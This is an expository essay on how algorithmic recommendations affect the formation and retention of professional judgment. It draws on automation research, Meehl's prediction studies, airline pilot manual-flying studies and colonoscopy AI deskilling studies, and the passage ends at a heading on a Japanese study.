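# Training and Sustaining Professional Judgment When Algorithms Supply Recommendations

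## Judgment, professional formation and what algorithmic advice changes

Professional judgment is the ability to decide a particular case well when rules and data do not settle it, and to give reasons for the decision. A doctor uses it when a patient's symptoms fit two diseases, and a judge uses it when two defendants with similar records seem to pose different risks. Many professionals now receive algorithmic recommendations when they make decisions. An algorithmic recommendation is a score, flag, diagnosis or proposed action that a computer system produces for a person who keeps formal authority to decide. The system may be a simple points tally or a large neural network.

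Someone who regularly follows good advice may make better decisions while becoming less able to decide alone. Whether people defer to advice is therefore a separate question from whether they lose skill or never develop it, and answering both would not show whether training or a supervisory role would help. Evidence on one of these questions is easily mistaken for evidence on another.

### How judgment forms

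Aristotle called the capacity *phronesis*, usually translated as "practical wisdom". He wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that young people can become good at geometry but hardly ever become practically wise, because practical wisdom concerns particular cases, which people come to know only through experience.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, a specialist in operations research, divided that experience into stages. In their 1986 version, novices follow rules that ignore context, and advanced beginners start to notice features of a situation that no rule mentions. Competent performers face more features than anyone can weigh, so they choose a plan and feel responsible for how it turns out. Proficient performers see at once what matters but still have to work out what to do, while experts mostly see what to do at once as well. The stages are more a description than a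 measured result. The competent stage is the most relevant here because the brothers thought that having a personal stake in one's own choice helps a learner advance.

Donald Schön, in *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), objected to the view of professional work as applied science. He argued that much of the work is deciding what the problem is. A practitioner tries something, gets an unexpected result and revises his understanding of the case while still working on it.

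Formation is the long process by which a professional acquires skill, habits of attention and a sense of responsibility through study, supervised practice and feedback. *Ontological deskilling* (Germenis, 2026) describes this process in medicine. Students first learn disease categories as explicit statements. With practice, the categories turn into "illness scripts", stored patterns of how a disease usually presents, and these direct a doctor's attention before deliberate analysis begins. *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues) points out that teaching hospitals build these scripts by giving novices progressively harder cases under supervision. Novices start with routine cases, which are also the cases that software handles most readily.

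### How a recommendation acts on the person deciding

Suppose a junior doctor in an emergency department opens a patient's record and finds that software has already proposed pneumonia. People's later estimates tend to shift toward the first answer they see, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The doctor now asks whether pneumonia is plausible, which it usually is in a patient with a cough, instead of asking what is wrong with this patient.

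A clinician who already has a plausible answer has less reason to order the test or ask the question that might contradict it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe over-reliance similarly, saying that people treat the suggestion as a strong guideline and do not seek or process more information. This strengthens her anchoring on the suggestion, because she never collects the evidence that might change her mind.

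Her sense of responsibility may also shift, though the evidence for this is thin. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on industrial process control, cites a 1972 observation that operators under light workloads seemed willing to let the computer carry most of the responsibility for assigning tasks. Under heavy workloads, they overrode it much more often. This observation is about who did the work, so it is weak evidence of how responsible they felt. On the Dreyfus account, such a shift would matter a good deal, because a doctor who approves a proposal has not staked anything on a plan of her own.

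The slowest effect is that the doctor loses practice with feedback. If she had made her own diagnosis and an X-ray had shown it was wrong, she would have learned something about her own reasoning, whereas when she confirms the software's proposal, she learns from the X-ray whether the software was right. Bainbridge noted that operators who follow advice react more slowly, and in a less integrated way, than operators who work out the sequence of actions themselves, and that they get no practice in thinking the problem through. The doctor loses almost nothing from one such case, but she will see thousands during her training.

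### Deference and changes in skill

Deference means adopting a recommendation, right or wrong, in place of one's own assessment. It can be sensible, but automation bias is the harmful kind, the tendency to follow a system's wrong advice or to miss what it fails to flag. An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation, and it too can be right or wrong.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, sort decisions into eight patterns according to whether the person's unaided judgment, the algorithm's advice and the final decision were each correct. A doctor who was right at first but decided wrongly after seeing wrong advice fits the pattern they associate with automation bias. If she stayed right despite the wrong advice, she made a corrective override. Telling the patterns apart requires knowing what the person thought before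 seeing the advice, and a workplace that displays the advice at once has no record of that.

All of this concerns decisions that people make with the system running. Skill shows only when it is off, and there the literature has a separate set of terms:

- **Deskilling** is the loss of a skill that a person once had.
- **Never-skilling** is the failure to acquire a skill because the system did the work during training.
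- **Mis-skilling** is learning the system's errors or biases as if they were sound practice.
- **Upskilling** is an improvement in unassisted performance that results from having worked with the system.

Berzin and Topol first described the three harmful changes together, according to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, and Ke and colleagues developed the concept of never-skilling for medical education. Natali and colleagues use "upskilling inhibition" for nearly the same thing. The line between deskilling in veterans and never-skilling in trainees is blurred. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* observes that a clinician with long general experience is a novice again when she meets a presentation for which her illness script is weak or missing.

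The same article cites, as evidence of mis-skilling, cases in which clinicians abandoned a correct first judgment after an AI system gave them wrong advice. These cases seem insufficient, because each shows only automation bias on one occasion. Mis-skilling would require the clinician to make the same error later without the system, and observing the assisted decision cannot establish that.

Such confusions persist partly because few researchers have measured skill directly. The 22 articles in the systematic part of Natali and colleagues' review were interview studies, reviews, essays and opinion pieces, so they document clinicians' and scholars' fears more than actual changes in performance. A Polish colonoscopy study published in 2025 is among the few to compare doctors' unassisted performance before and after they began using AI. Some authors also worry about losses beyond technical skill,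 such as "moral deskilling", a loss of competence in making moral decisions.

One commonly proposed remedy is AI literacy, which means knowing what an AI system does, where it fails and how to use its output. *AI In Dental Education* distinguishes between a general understanding of AI, knowledge of its applications in one's own field, and the ability to check a particular output against clinical evidence and one's own independent reasoning. The article describes this last ability as the best protection against never-skilling and mis-skilling. This is circular, because a student who has not yet learned to reason independently has no reasoning of her own to check the output against.

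### Bainbridge's argument about automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers automate the parts of a job they can specify and leave the rest to the operator. The rest is mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Both tasks require someone who has been running the process, but automation has stopped the operator from doing so.

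She begins with what happens when an operator takes over from an automated system. When moving a process to a new level, an experienced operator makes few adjustments and the output rises smoothly, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. Physical skills decay without use, so a veteran who has spent a long time monitoring may now be an inexperienced operator. He also takes over when something has gone wrong and the situation demands unusual actions, so he needs more skill than average.

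Knowledge also depends on use. People easily recall what they use often, but operators develop the understanding needed to devise a new strategy for an unfamiliar fault only by applying what they know and getting feedback on whether it worked. They retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned their skills under manual control, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. Writers on medicine now call this failure to acquire skills "never-skilling".

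The duty to watch the system is now called human oversight, which means being assigned to monitor a system's output and to disregard, correct or stop it. Bainbridge doubted that people can do this. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The deeper difficulty is that a company installs the computer because it decides better than the operator, and then asks the operator to judge whether it has decided well. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since the operator has no good reason to prefer his own answer when the two disagree.

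She suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator if management rejected that idea. Because nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, she recommended that training teach general strategies instead of fixed responses. She added that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because they give operators the least practice.

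The paper draws on a small number of studies and on observations of industrial plants, and it deals with continuous processes under time pressure. Radiologists and judges decide cases one at a time rather than watching a dial for hours, so the half-hour limit on vigilance does not directly apply to them. The point about practice carries over as a prediction that still needs testing in each occupation.

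### The skilling effect

Testing the prediction is harder than it looks. The obvious method compares people's unassisted performance before they had the tool with their performance after it is gone. But people change for other reasons over the same months: they gain experience, or the mix of cases shifts. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define a quantity that removes this problem. The skilling effect is unassisted performance after exposure to a system, minus what it would have been had the person never been exposed. In their notation:

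$$\lambda_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big( Y_{it}\big(D_{it}(\mathbf{1}^{<t},0)\big) - Y_{it}\big(D_{it}(\mathbf{0}^{\le t})\big) \Big)$$

Here *N* is the number of decision-makers, *i* indexes them, and *t* is time. *D* is the person's decision and *Y* is its outcome, which can simply be whether the decision was correct. (**1**^<*t*^, 0) denotes a history in which the person had assistance on every decision before *t* and none at *t*, and **0**^≤*t*^ denotes one with no assistance up to and including *t*. A negative λ suggests deskilling and a positive λ suggests upskilling.

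A hypothetical example shows why the comparison group matters. Two groups of doctors both start at 80% accuracy. One group uses a tool for a year and then loses access to it, while the other never has it.

| Group (invented figures) | At the start, no tool | With the tool | At the end, no tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the tool | 80% | 88% | 76% |
| Never had the tool | 80% | – | 82% |

The before-and-after change is 76 − 80, or −4 points. The skilling effect is 76 − 82, or −6 points. The two-point difference is improvement the first group would have made but did not.

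For trainees, the two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. In another invented example, students score 60% before using a tool and 70% without it a year later, while classmates who never used it reach 78%. A before-and-after study would report a gain of 10 points, but the skilling effect is −8. This is never-skilling, and a study that follows only the students with the tool cannot detect it. A negative λ therefore covers more than deskilling in the strict sense, since these students lost no skill they once had.

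Wang and Baiocchi also define three effects for the period when the tool is on. The global effect compares people who have always had assistance with people who have never had it. It is the sum of the immediate effect of using the tool for the first time and the habituation effect, the further change due to having used it before. Suppose that in the doctors' example first-time users would now score 90% with the tool, while regular users still score 88% with it. The immediate effect is then +8 points, the habituation effect −2 and the global effect +6. So a tool can help a great deal, help regular users slightly less than newcomers, and still leave those regular users doing worse than their colleagues once it is gone.

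No one can both use a tool for a year and go without it, so an experiment has to estimate λ by comparing groups. Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning people to have assistance throughout, to have none, to start at staggered times or to stop at staggered times. At each point, they would compare people whose assistance has just stopped with people who have not yet had any. A common alternative randomizes each decision, so that the same doctor sees advice for one patient and not for the next. This contaminates the comparison because she has already been exposed to the tool when she makes her unassisted decisions. Of the 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 addressed changes in behavior over repeated use.

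A negative λ is ambiguous because it compares people at the moment the tool is removed. A poor result might reflect lost skill or a few days of disorientation in someone used to working with the tool. Only continued testing without the tool would distinguish the two.

### Meehl's objection

Bainbridge assumed that the operator's skill was worth keeping, but Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gave reasons to doubt this for a large class of professional decisions. His 1954 book compared clinical prediction, in which a professional weighs the facts in their head, with statistical prediction, in which a formula or table combines them. Grove and Meehl (1996) recount in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the statistical method did as well or better in all of the roughly 20 studies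 available in 1954.

In the earliest study they know of, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 background factors were favorable for each of 3,000 offenders paroled in Illinois. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole and markedly worse at predicting failure, and they left a sizable share of cases undecided.

By 1996 Grove had collected 136 studies that compared professionals' medical, psychological and social predictions with those of a formula. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the two were about equal in another 64, and the professionals were clearly more accurate in 8. A difference counted as clear if it was at least roughly as large as 60% correct against 50%. In most of the studies the professionals had all the information the formula used, and more. Neither their experience nor their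 years of training made much difference to how accurate they were relative to the formula.

That last finding is the most uncomfortable for anyone who wants to protect professional formation. If years of practice do not make professionals better at prediction, they lose little by giving up that practice, and where the algorithm decides better, losing the skill may do no harm. A hospital that preserved unaided diagnosis and missed more tumors as a result would have to justify that choice to its patients.

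Defenders of professional skill have several replies. The simplest is that systems fail. When a network goes down or a vendor withdraws a product, someone still has to decide. The strength of this argument depends on how often systems fail and what the fallback is. Burgess's tally takes only pencil and paper, so for some decisions a simple formula may be a cheaper backup than keeping thousands of people in practice.

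Other cases lie outside the data used to build the formula. In the standard example, from Meehl, a formula gives a 90% chance that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The data can also become outdated. Germenis argues that precision medicine, which groups patients by molecular markers and predicted risk, keeps changing what counts as a disease, so a doctor's skills may no longer fit her cases even if they haven't declined. An algorithm trained on the older categories would have the same problem, so this is more a reason to keep people learning than to trust what they already know.

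A prisoner refused parole can ask why, and an official who can only repeat a score has not given him a reason. Meehl's side can answer that a list of 21 factors is much easier to contest than a psychiatrist's impression. That answer is weaker when the system is a neural network. It also leaves out part of the decision, because a forecast of reoffending does not determine how much risk justifies keeping someone in prison.

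### Whether people catch the algorithm's errors

The remaining reply is that a skilled person can notice when the algorithm is wrong. Campagner and colleagues' framework shows what this requires. Assume that when person and algorithm agree, nobody departs from the shared answer. Then the pair beats the algorithm alone only if

$$\Pr(101) > \Pr(010)$$

where the digits record whether the person, the algorithm and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0). In words, corrective overrides must outnumber mistaken ones. Say that an algorithm errs in 100 of 1,000 cases. A doctor who rescues 30 of those and spoils 40 of the other 900 leaves patients worse off than the algorithm would have, even though she caught nearly a third of its errors.

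In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found what they call a "dominance trap", in which people can contribute less to catching an algorithm's remaining errors when it has a strong advantage over them. In their analysis, people and algorithms can still perform better together despite automation bias, so long as they tend to err on different cases.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on people working with AI, published between January 2020 and June 2023. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision. Measured by Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

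The average covers two opposite results. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. With photographs of birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. They hypothesize that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. If so, skill makes an override worth having. But the comparison is between different tasks, so it does not show that people would lose their advantage with the bird photographs if they lost their skill. A follower of Meehl could also cite the hotel reviews as a reason to remove the person.

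Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since pooled experiments on generative AI, with almost no overlap between the two sets of studies, and found the same pattern. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, across 1,955 results from 420 papers, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The second estimate rests on only 171 results, since few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents did the searching, screening and extraction, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures call for some caution. The researchers add that their estimates do not establish how collaboration affects learning or retaining skills.

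The two syntheses differ on explanations. In the 2024 synthesis, explaining the AI's advice made no significant difference, whereas in the 2026 synthesis explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Giving the person and the AI different parts of a task was also associated with better results in 2026. These are associations across very different experiments, and a division of labor that raises accuracy also determines which parts of the task people keep practicing.

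## Airline pilots: practice required by regulators under automation

Airline pilots have shared the work of flying with automatic systems for decades, and regulators have had to decide which tasks pilots must keep practicing. Few professions have such long experience of maintaining skills under automation. Researchers can also switch off the automation in a realistic simulator and measure how pilots perform, which is hard to do with judges or caseworkers.

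### What the cockpit systems do

The autopilot moves the aircraft's controls. The flight director calculates and displays the control movements needed, and the pilot makes them by hand. Inside Science, a science news service, describes pilots who turn off only the autopilot as obeying the computer's instructions. If they also turn off the flight director, they have to work out what to do from their instruments, which pilots call flying on "raw data".

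Of the two, the flight director resembles an algorithmic recommendation, because it suggests an action and a person decides whether to take it. But its guidance changes from moment to moment and helps the crew fly a route they have already chosen, so following it takes little deliberation.

Two other systems automate mental work. The flight management computer tracks the aircraft's position and steers it from one point on the route to the next. An alerting system monitors the instruments, identifies failures and recommends what to do about many of them. Its output is closer to a suggested diagnosis than anything the flight director displays.

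### Hand skills and mental skills

In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer published a study of pilots whom they had trained to proficiency and then tested after four months without flying. The pilots kept their well-learned hand-eye skills but became significantly worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognizing abnormal situations. Airline pilots now fly constantly, but with the automation on. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked whether these pilots' unused skills fade in the same pattern.

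In a simulator study, 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, each flew with the autopilot, then by hand with the flight director, then by hand using only raw instrument data. A second pilot in the cockpit did routine tasks on request but offered no advice. Eleven of the 16 said they at least sometimes turned off the autopilot on real flights to stay in practice, but only two said they ever turned off the flight director too.

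The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well. While descending toward the airport, they missed 10% of their assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet when flying by hand, compared with 2% with the autopilot. The differences in this phase were not statistically significant, but the study had so few pilots that it could easily have missed a real one. The pilots had the clearest trouble when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, which was the busiest phase. In that phase, they strayed from the assigned speed 38% of the time in one hand-flown condition and 6% in the other.

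The pilots did worse at navigation. Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer and had them navigate by radio beacons on the ground.

| Task without the flight management computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune the beacon receiver | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
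| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading afterward | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot made no errors. Nearly all the pilots still remembered how to use the equipment, but they failed to keep checking the chart, establish where they were and decide what came next.

The researchers also disabled the failure warnings and introduced faults. When a pilot's altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 disregarded the flight director and followed the faulty instrument until they were more than 300 feet off. They mistakenly overrode the automation, which is the opposite of automation bias. All five pilots who never checked the other altimeters made this error, as did seven of the eleven who checked. In another test, the researchers made every airspeed reading false, and 15 pilots followed the readings until the stall warning sounded. Wings stall, losing lift, when they meet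 the air at too steep an angle. Fourteen pilots lowered the nose, but only five added thrust, and half set off the warning at least four times.

Casner and colleagues had no comparison group of pilots who had avoided automation and no earlier scores for these 16 pilots, so their results do not show how much automation changed the pilots' skills. Loss of skill is still the most likely explanation for the navigation results, because all 16 said they had trained thoroughly with beacons at the start of their careers and none said they still practiced with them.

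Pilots' skills may depend on attention as well as practice. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow the flight during the time automation frees up keep their mental skills, while those whose minds wander lose them. If so, supervising the automation would be a form of practice. But less capable pilots may be more prone to mind-wandering, and correlations among 16 people cannot rule that out.

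### Recent practice against long experience

*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. Because volunteers for a flying test tend to be good at flying, the researchers selected pilots at random from an airline, which scheduled the test as part of their work. The captains averaged about 15,000 flying hours but only 3.4 landings in the previous month, while the first officers averaged about 3,400 hours and 16.6 landings.

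Near the end of a simulated flight to Munich, the autopilot and flight director failed, and the pilots had to land using raw instrument data. Licensing standards allow a deviation of up to one dot on the instruments that show whether the aircraft is lined up with the runway and on the right descent path. Seven captains (26%) and two first officers (7%) exceeded that limit. The captains were 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of practice.

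Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, separated some of these factors by testing 126 randomly selected captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet was the best predictor of precision, and long-haul pilots did worse. They concluded that recent practice mattered significantly more than total flying hours or time since flight school. The result is harder to attribute to rank, but pilots were not randomly assigned to fleets, so other differences between the fleets could contribute.

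These findings look worse for pilots' hand-flying than Casner's, partly because the standards differ. Casner and colleagues counted a pilot as off course only when the needle reached the end of its scale, while the one-dot limit is stricter. Another small study, Gillen's *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), also found weak hand-flying. Its 30 airline pilots flew five basic maneuvers without automation and performed below the standard for a US airline pilot's license. Haslbeck and colleagues report that pilots in an earlier study by Gillen rated their skills higher than their simulator performance justified, which is a reason not to rely on professionals to notice their own decline.

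### Air France 447 and the rules on manual flying

On June 1, 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed probes of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, causing false airspeed readings. The autopilot disconnected, the crew's control inputs led to a stall, and all 228 people on board died. The BEA, the French accident investigation agency, found in its 2012 final report that the copilots had received no high-altitude training in manual flying or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

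Haslbeck and colleagues cite the crash as a prominent sign that pilots lack manual skills. But if the copilots had never practiced hand-flying at high altitude, the investigation found a gap in what airlines taught, which is weak evidence that automation had caused the copilots to lose a skill they once had.

In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a Safety Alert for Operators, after an analysis of flight data found an increase in manual handling errors. The agency warned that continuous use of automation could weaken a pilot's ability to recover quickly when something went wrong, and it encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low. These alerts make recommendations that airlines are not required to follow.

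The binding rules concern the simulator. As the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations stood in July 2026, US airlines had to train pilots in an advanced full flight simulator to do the following by hand:

- fly slowly
- handle a loss of reliable airspeed
- fly a departure and an arrival on instruments
- recover from an upset, meaning an unintended and dangerous attitude or speed
- recover from a bounced landing

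The training also includes recovery from a full stall. The nonprofit Flight Safety Foundation says the requirement covers both initial and recurrent training. The FAA did not require compliance until March 12, 2019, almost ten years after Air France 447.

Another section of the code, *Proficiency checks*, requires a captain to have passed a check in the type of aircraft flown within the past 12 months. The captain must also have completed either a check or an approved simulator course within the past six months.

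No comparable US rule requires pilots to fly passenger flights by hand for a minimum number of hours. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) encourages them to occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals, and possibly entire flights, manually, much as Bainbridge suggested that plant operators take manual control for part of each shift. It leaves the decision to the captain, who has to weigh the weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience. It also advises airlines against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

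The FAA's current guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), repeats that advice and has no legal force of its own. It adds that accident and incident reports show a pattern of manual flying errors in abnormal situations that stem more from poor thinking than from poor handling, which fits what Casner and colleagues had found. The guidance also warns that many required exercises are so familiar that pilots may pass them without showing how skilled they are, and it recommends adding unexpected scenarios. Casner's study gives some support to this, because pilots who said they practiced puzzling instrument readings in recurrent training handled the three faults no better than the rest.

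It is uncertain whether the rules preserve skill. The simulator studies all predate the 2019 deadline. In the 2014 comparison by Haslbeck and colleagues, captains flew less precisely than first officers, even though both groups had four simulator sessions a year. This suggests that periodic sessions do not make up for infrequent flying, although the captains' latest sessions had focused more on command decisions. The FAA later planned a survey of 324 respondents to find out how airlines had responded to its 2017 alert, which suggests that a regulator may know little about practice that it only encourages.

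### How far the lessons reach

Aviation has advantages that many professions lack. A pilot who drifts off the descent path sees a needle move within seconds. Simulators are realistic enough that regulators require their use, and an acceptable approach is defined by a one-dot limit on the needle's deviation. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a shadow was cancer, and a judge who jails a defendant before trial never finds out whether that person would have fled.

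Aviation's firmest standards also cover the skill least like professional judgment, keeping a needle centered, which is easy to score. Pilots did worse at working out why two instruments disagree, which is closer to diagnosis. Even that task had a correct answer, and there is often none when a caseworker decides whether a child is safe at home.

In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026) draw on aviation to make five proposals for medicine. The team includes eye specialists and members of Lufthansa's flight safety department. The article argues for the proposals but presents no new data. They acknowledge that patients vary more than aircraft and that aviation has stronger central oversight, so they offer general principles rather than a detailed plan.

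Ong and colleagues' proposal to measure clinicians' performance without AI depends heavily on agreed standards. They cite the British screening program for diabetic eye disease, which regularly tests the people who grade its images. Those tests work because others can establish what a grader should have seen. Ong and colleagues also suggest monitoring how often clinicians agree with the AI, but high agreement could mean that clinicians rely on it too much or that both are usually right. Telling which is true requires knowing the correct answers.

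They go further than the FAA by suggesting "manual proficiency quotas", set amounts of work done without AI. Aviation provides no evidence for how large a quota should be, but one could still make sense in medicine as a way to collect measurements, which is part of why they want one. They also write that skill decay from automation is predictable and reversible if actively addressed, but neither Casner's study nor Haslbeck's retrained pilots and retested them, so these studies don't show that the decay is reversible.

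Simulation is the proposal that most obviously depends on conditions found in aviation. Ong and colleagues report that the European Union requires pilots to complete 48 hours of simulator training every three years, and they want clinicians to rehearse cases in which the AI fails. A hospital could easily do this with old scans whose diagnoses were later confirmed. It would be harder to simulate a patient whose symptoms change in response to treatment, or a decision on which good clinicians disagree. Ong and colleagues also suggest unannounced breaks from AI during real work, which need a safe fallback but no simulator. A pilot who finds hand-flying too demanding can usually turn the autopilot back on, but a missed diagnosis may go unnoticed until it has done harm.

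Ong and colleagues' advice on when to disengage automation depends on knowing the system's limits. Pilots who no longer understand what the automation is doing reduce it step by step and, if necessary, take over completely. Automatic landing systems have certified crosswind limits, so a crew knows in advance when not to use one. Generative AI can produce a confident but false answer and, as Ong and colleagues concede, has no such clear limit, so a doctor may have no signal that it is time to take over.

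Two of the proposals depend less on these conditions. Medical schools can teach AI literacy without a simulator, although that alone would not keep anyone in practice. They can also withhold AI tools until students have basic clinical competence, if they can test for it. Flight schools already follow this order, teaching manual flying before automation. Casner and colleagues warn that their most reassuring finding, that pilots retain their hand-flying skills well, may not hold if airlines cut back the early training in which pilots master those skills.

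## Endoscopists: three studies of skill after AI-assisted colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through a patient's large bowel and inspects the lining while drawing the tube back out. The main targets are adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer if they are not removed. Nobody knows at the time which adenomas a doctor has missed, so hospitals judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates tend to develop fewer cancers later. Computer-aided detection software analyzes the video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, the general term for such growths, and the doctor decides whether it is one. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomized trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7%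 of patients with the software and 36.7% without it. Her own unit at Stanford saw no such gain in a three-month trial and did not keep the software.

Finding polyps takes sustained attention more than reasoning, so it is only a small part of medical judgment. But detection can be measured the same way with the software on or off, so three research teams were able to test working doctors without it after they had used it. Detection fell in Poland, did not fall in Japan, and showed no clear change in Norway.

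### Poland: a fall within three months

Four Polish centers installed the software in late 2021 for ACCEPT, a randomized trial of AI in bowel cancer screening. From then on, it ran automatically on some days and was off on others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used the centers' records of diagnostic patients to compare unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before installation with those from the off days in the three months after it. They left out the first 100 procedures at each center to let the doctors get used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

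Across 1,443 unassisted procedures, the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. A drop of 1.6 points would be hard to notice in practice, but a drop of 10.5 points would be more than a third of the original detection rate.

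The doctors found advanced adenomas, the larger or more abnormal ones that are most likely to become cancer, at almost the same rate before (0.062 per colonoscopy) and after (0.063). This is only mildly reassuring, because they found few of them, about one for every 16 colonoscopies, and the confidence interval includes a rise or fall of almost half.

Patients in the later period were also slightly younger (a median of 59 years against 62), which should lower detection, and more of them were men (45.4% against 38.0%), which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference to the result. But the adjustment divided age only into under 60 and 60 or over, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown in more than a third of cases.

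Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, partway through the later period. The centers used the spare capacity to see people from their waiting lists, and the total number of procedures, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. If the people who had been waiting were less likely to have adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen even if the doctors performed just as well.

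The detection rate with the software on gives some support to that explanation. In the later period it was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% from before the software arrived. A change in the patients would lower detection both with and without the software. A loss of skill would do the same if the software made up for only part of it, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

The fall was also uneven among the doctors. The five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the overall drop. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. Rates also fell most at the two centers where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

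The study's most important gap is the absence of a comparison group of doctors who never had the software. Without one, nobody can calculate the software's effect on skill. Data from Polish centers that went through the same suspension of screening but had not installed the software would have shown how much of the fall would have happened without it.

### The argument over the Polish result

Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted in Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?*, called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling". A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats it more cautiously as an early signal and adds seasonal variation to the possible explanations. Zhou notes that the study did not record how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. She also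 notes that the detection rate was below the current American target of 35%.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less across the screen when the software was on. The experiment is evidence about assisted work and does not show that the habit persists when the software is off. They also cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support.

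In a letter with the same title as the Polish paper, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a more favorable interpretation, "skill reallocation". A doctor who can count on the software to flag polyps may put more effort into exposing hidden stretches of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this shift harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without the software, and scheduling regular practice without it. But the Polish data show no sign of a compensating gain. If doctors had used the freed attention to expose more of the bowel, one would expect assisted detection to rise above its old level, and it did not.

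In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worried about sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also become cancer and that the Polish detection rate did not include. In their reply, Budzyń and two of his colleagues agreed that any loss could be greater for these lesions because finding them takes more mental effort. They also agreed with a third correspondent, Kyle Lam, that the effect on less experienced doctors matters and that evidence about it is scarce. They described their study as a source of hypotheses and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

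The most consequential disagreement concerns the randomized trials that supported the software. In the later Polish period, the software seemed to raise detection by 2.9 points, from 22.4% to 25.3%, but even the higher figure was 3.1 points below the rate before the software arrived. Budzyń and colleagues infer that the trials may have exaggerated the benefit if the doctors in them did worse on unassisted patients because they were using the software on others. Zhou answers that this is hard to support without checking each trial's design, including whether the doctors who treated the unassisted patients had ever used the software.

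### Japan: three years of moving between rooms

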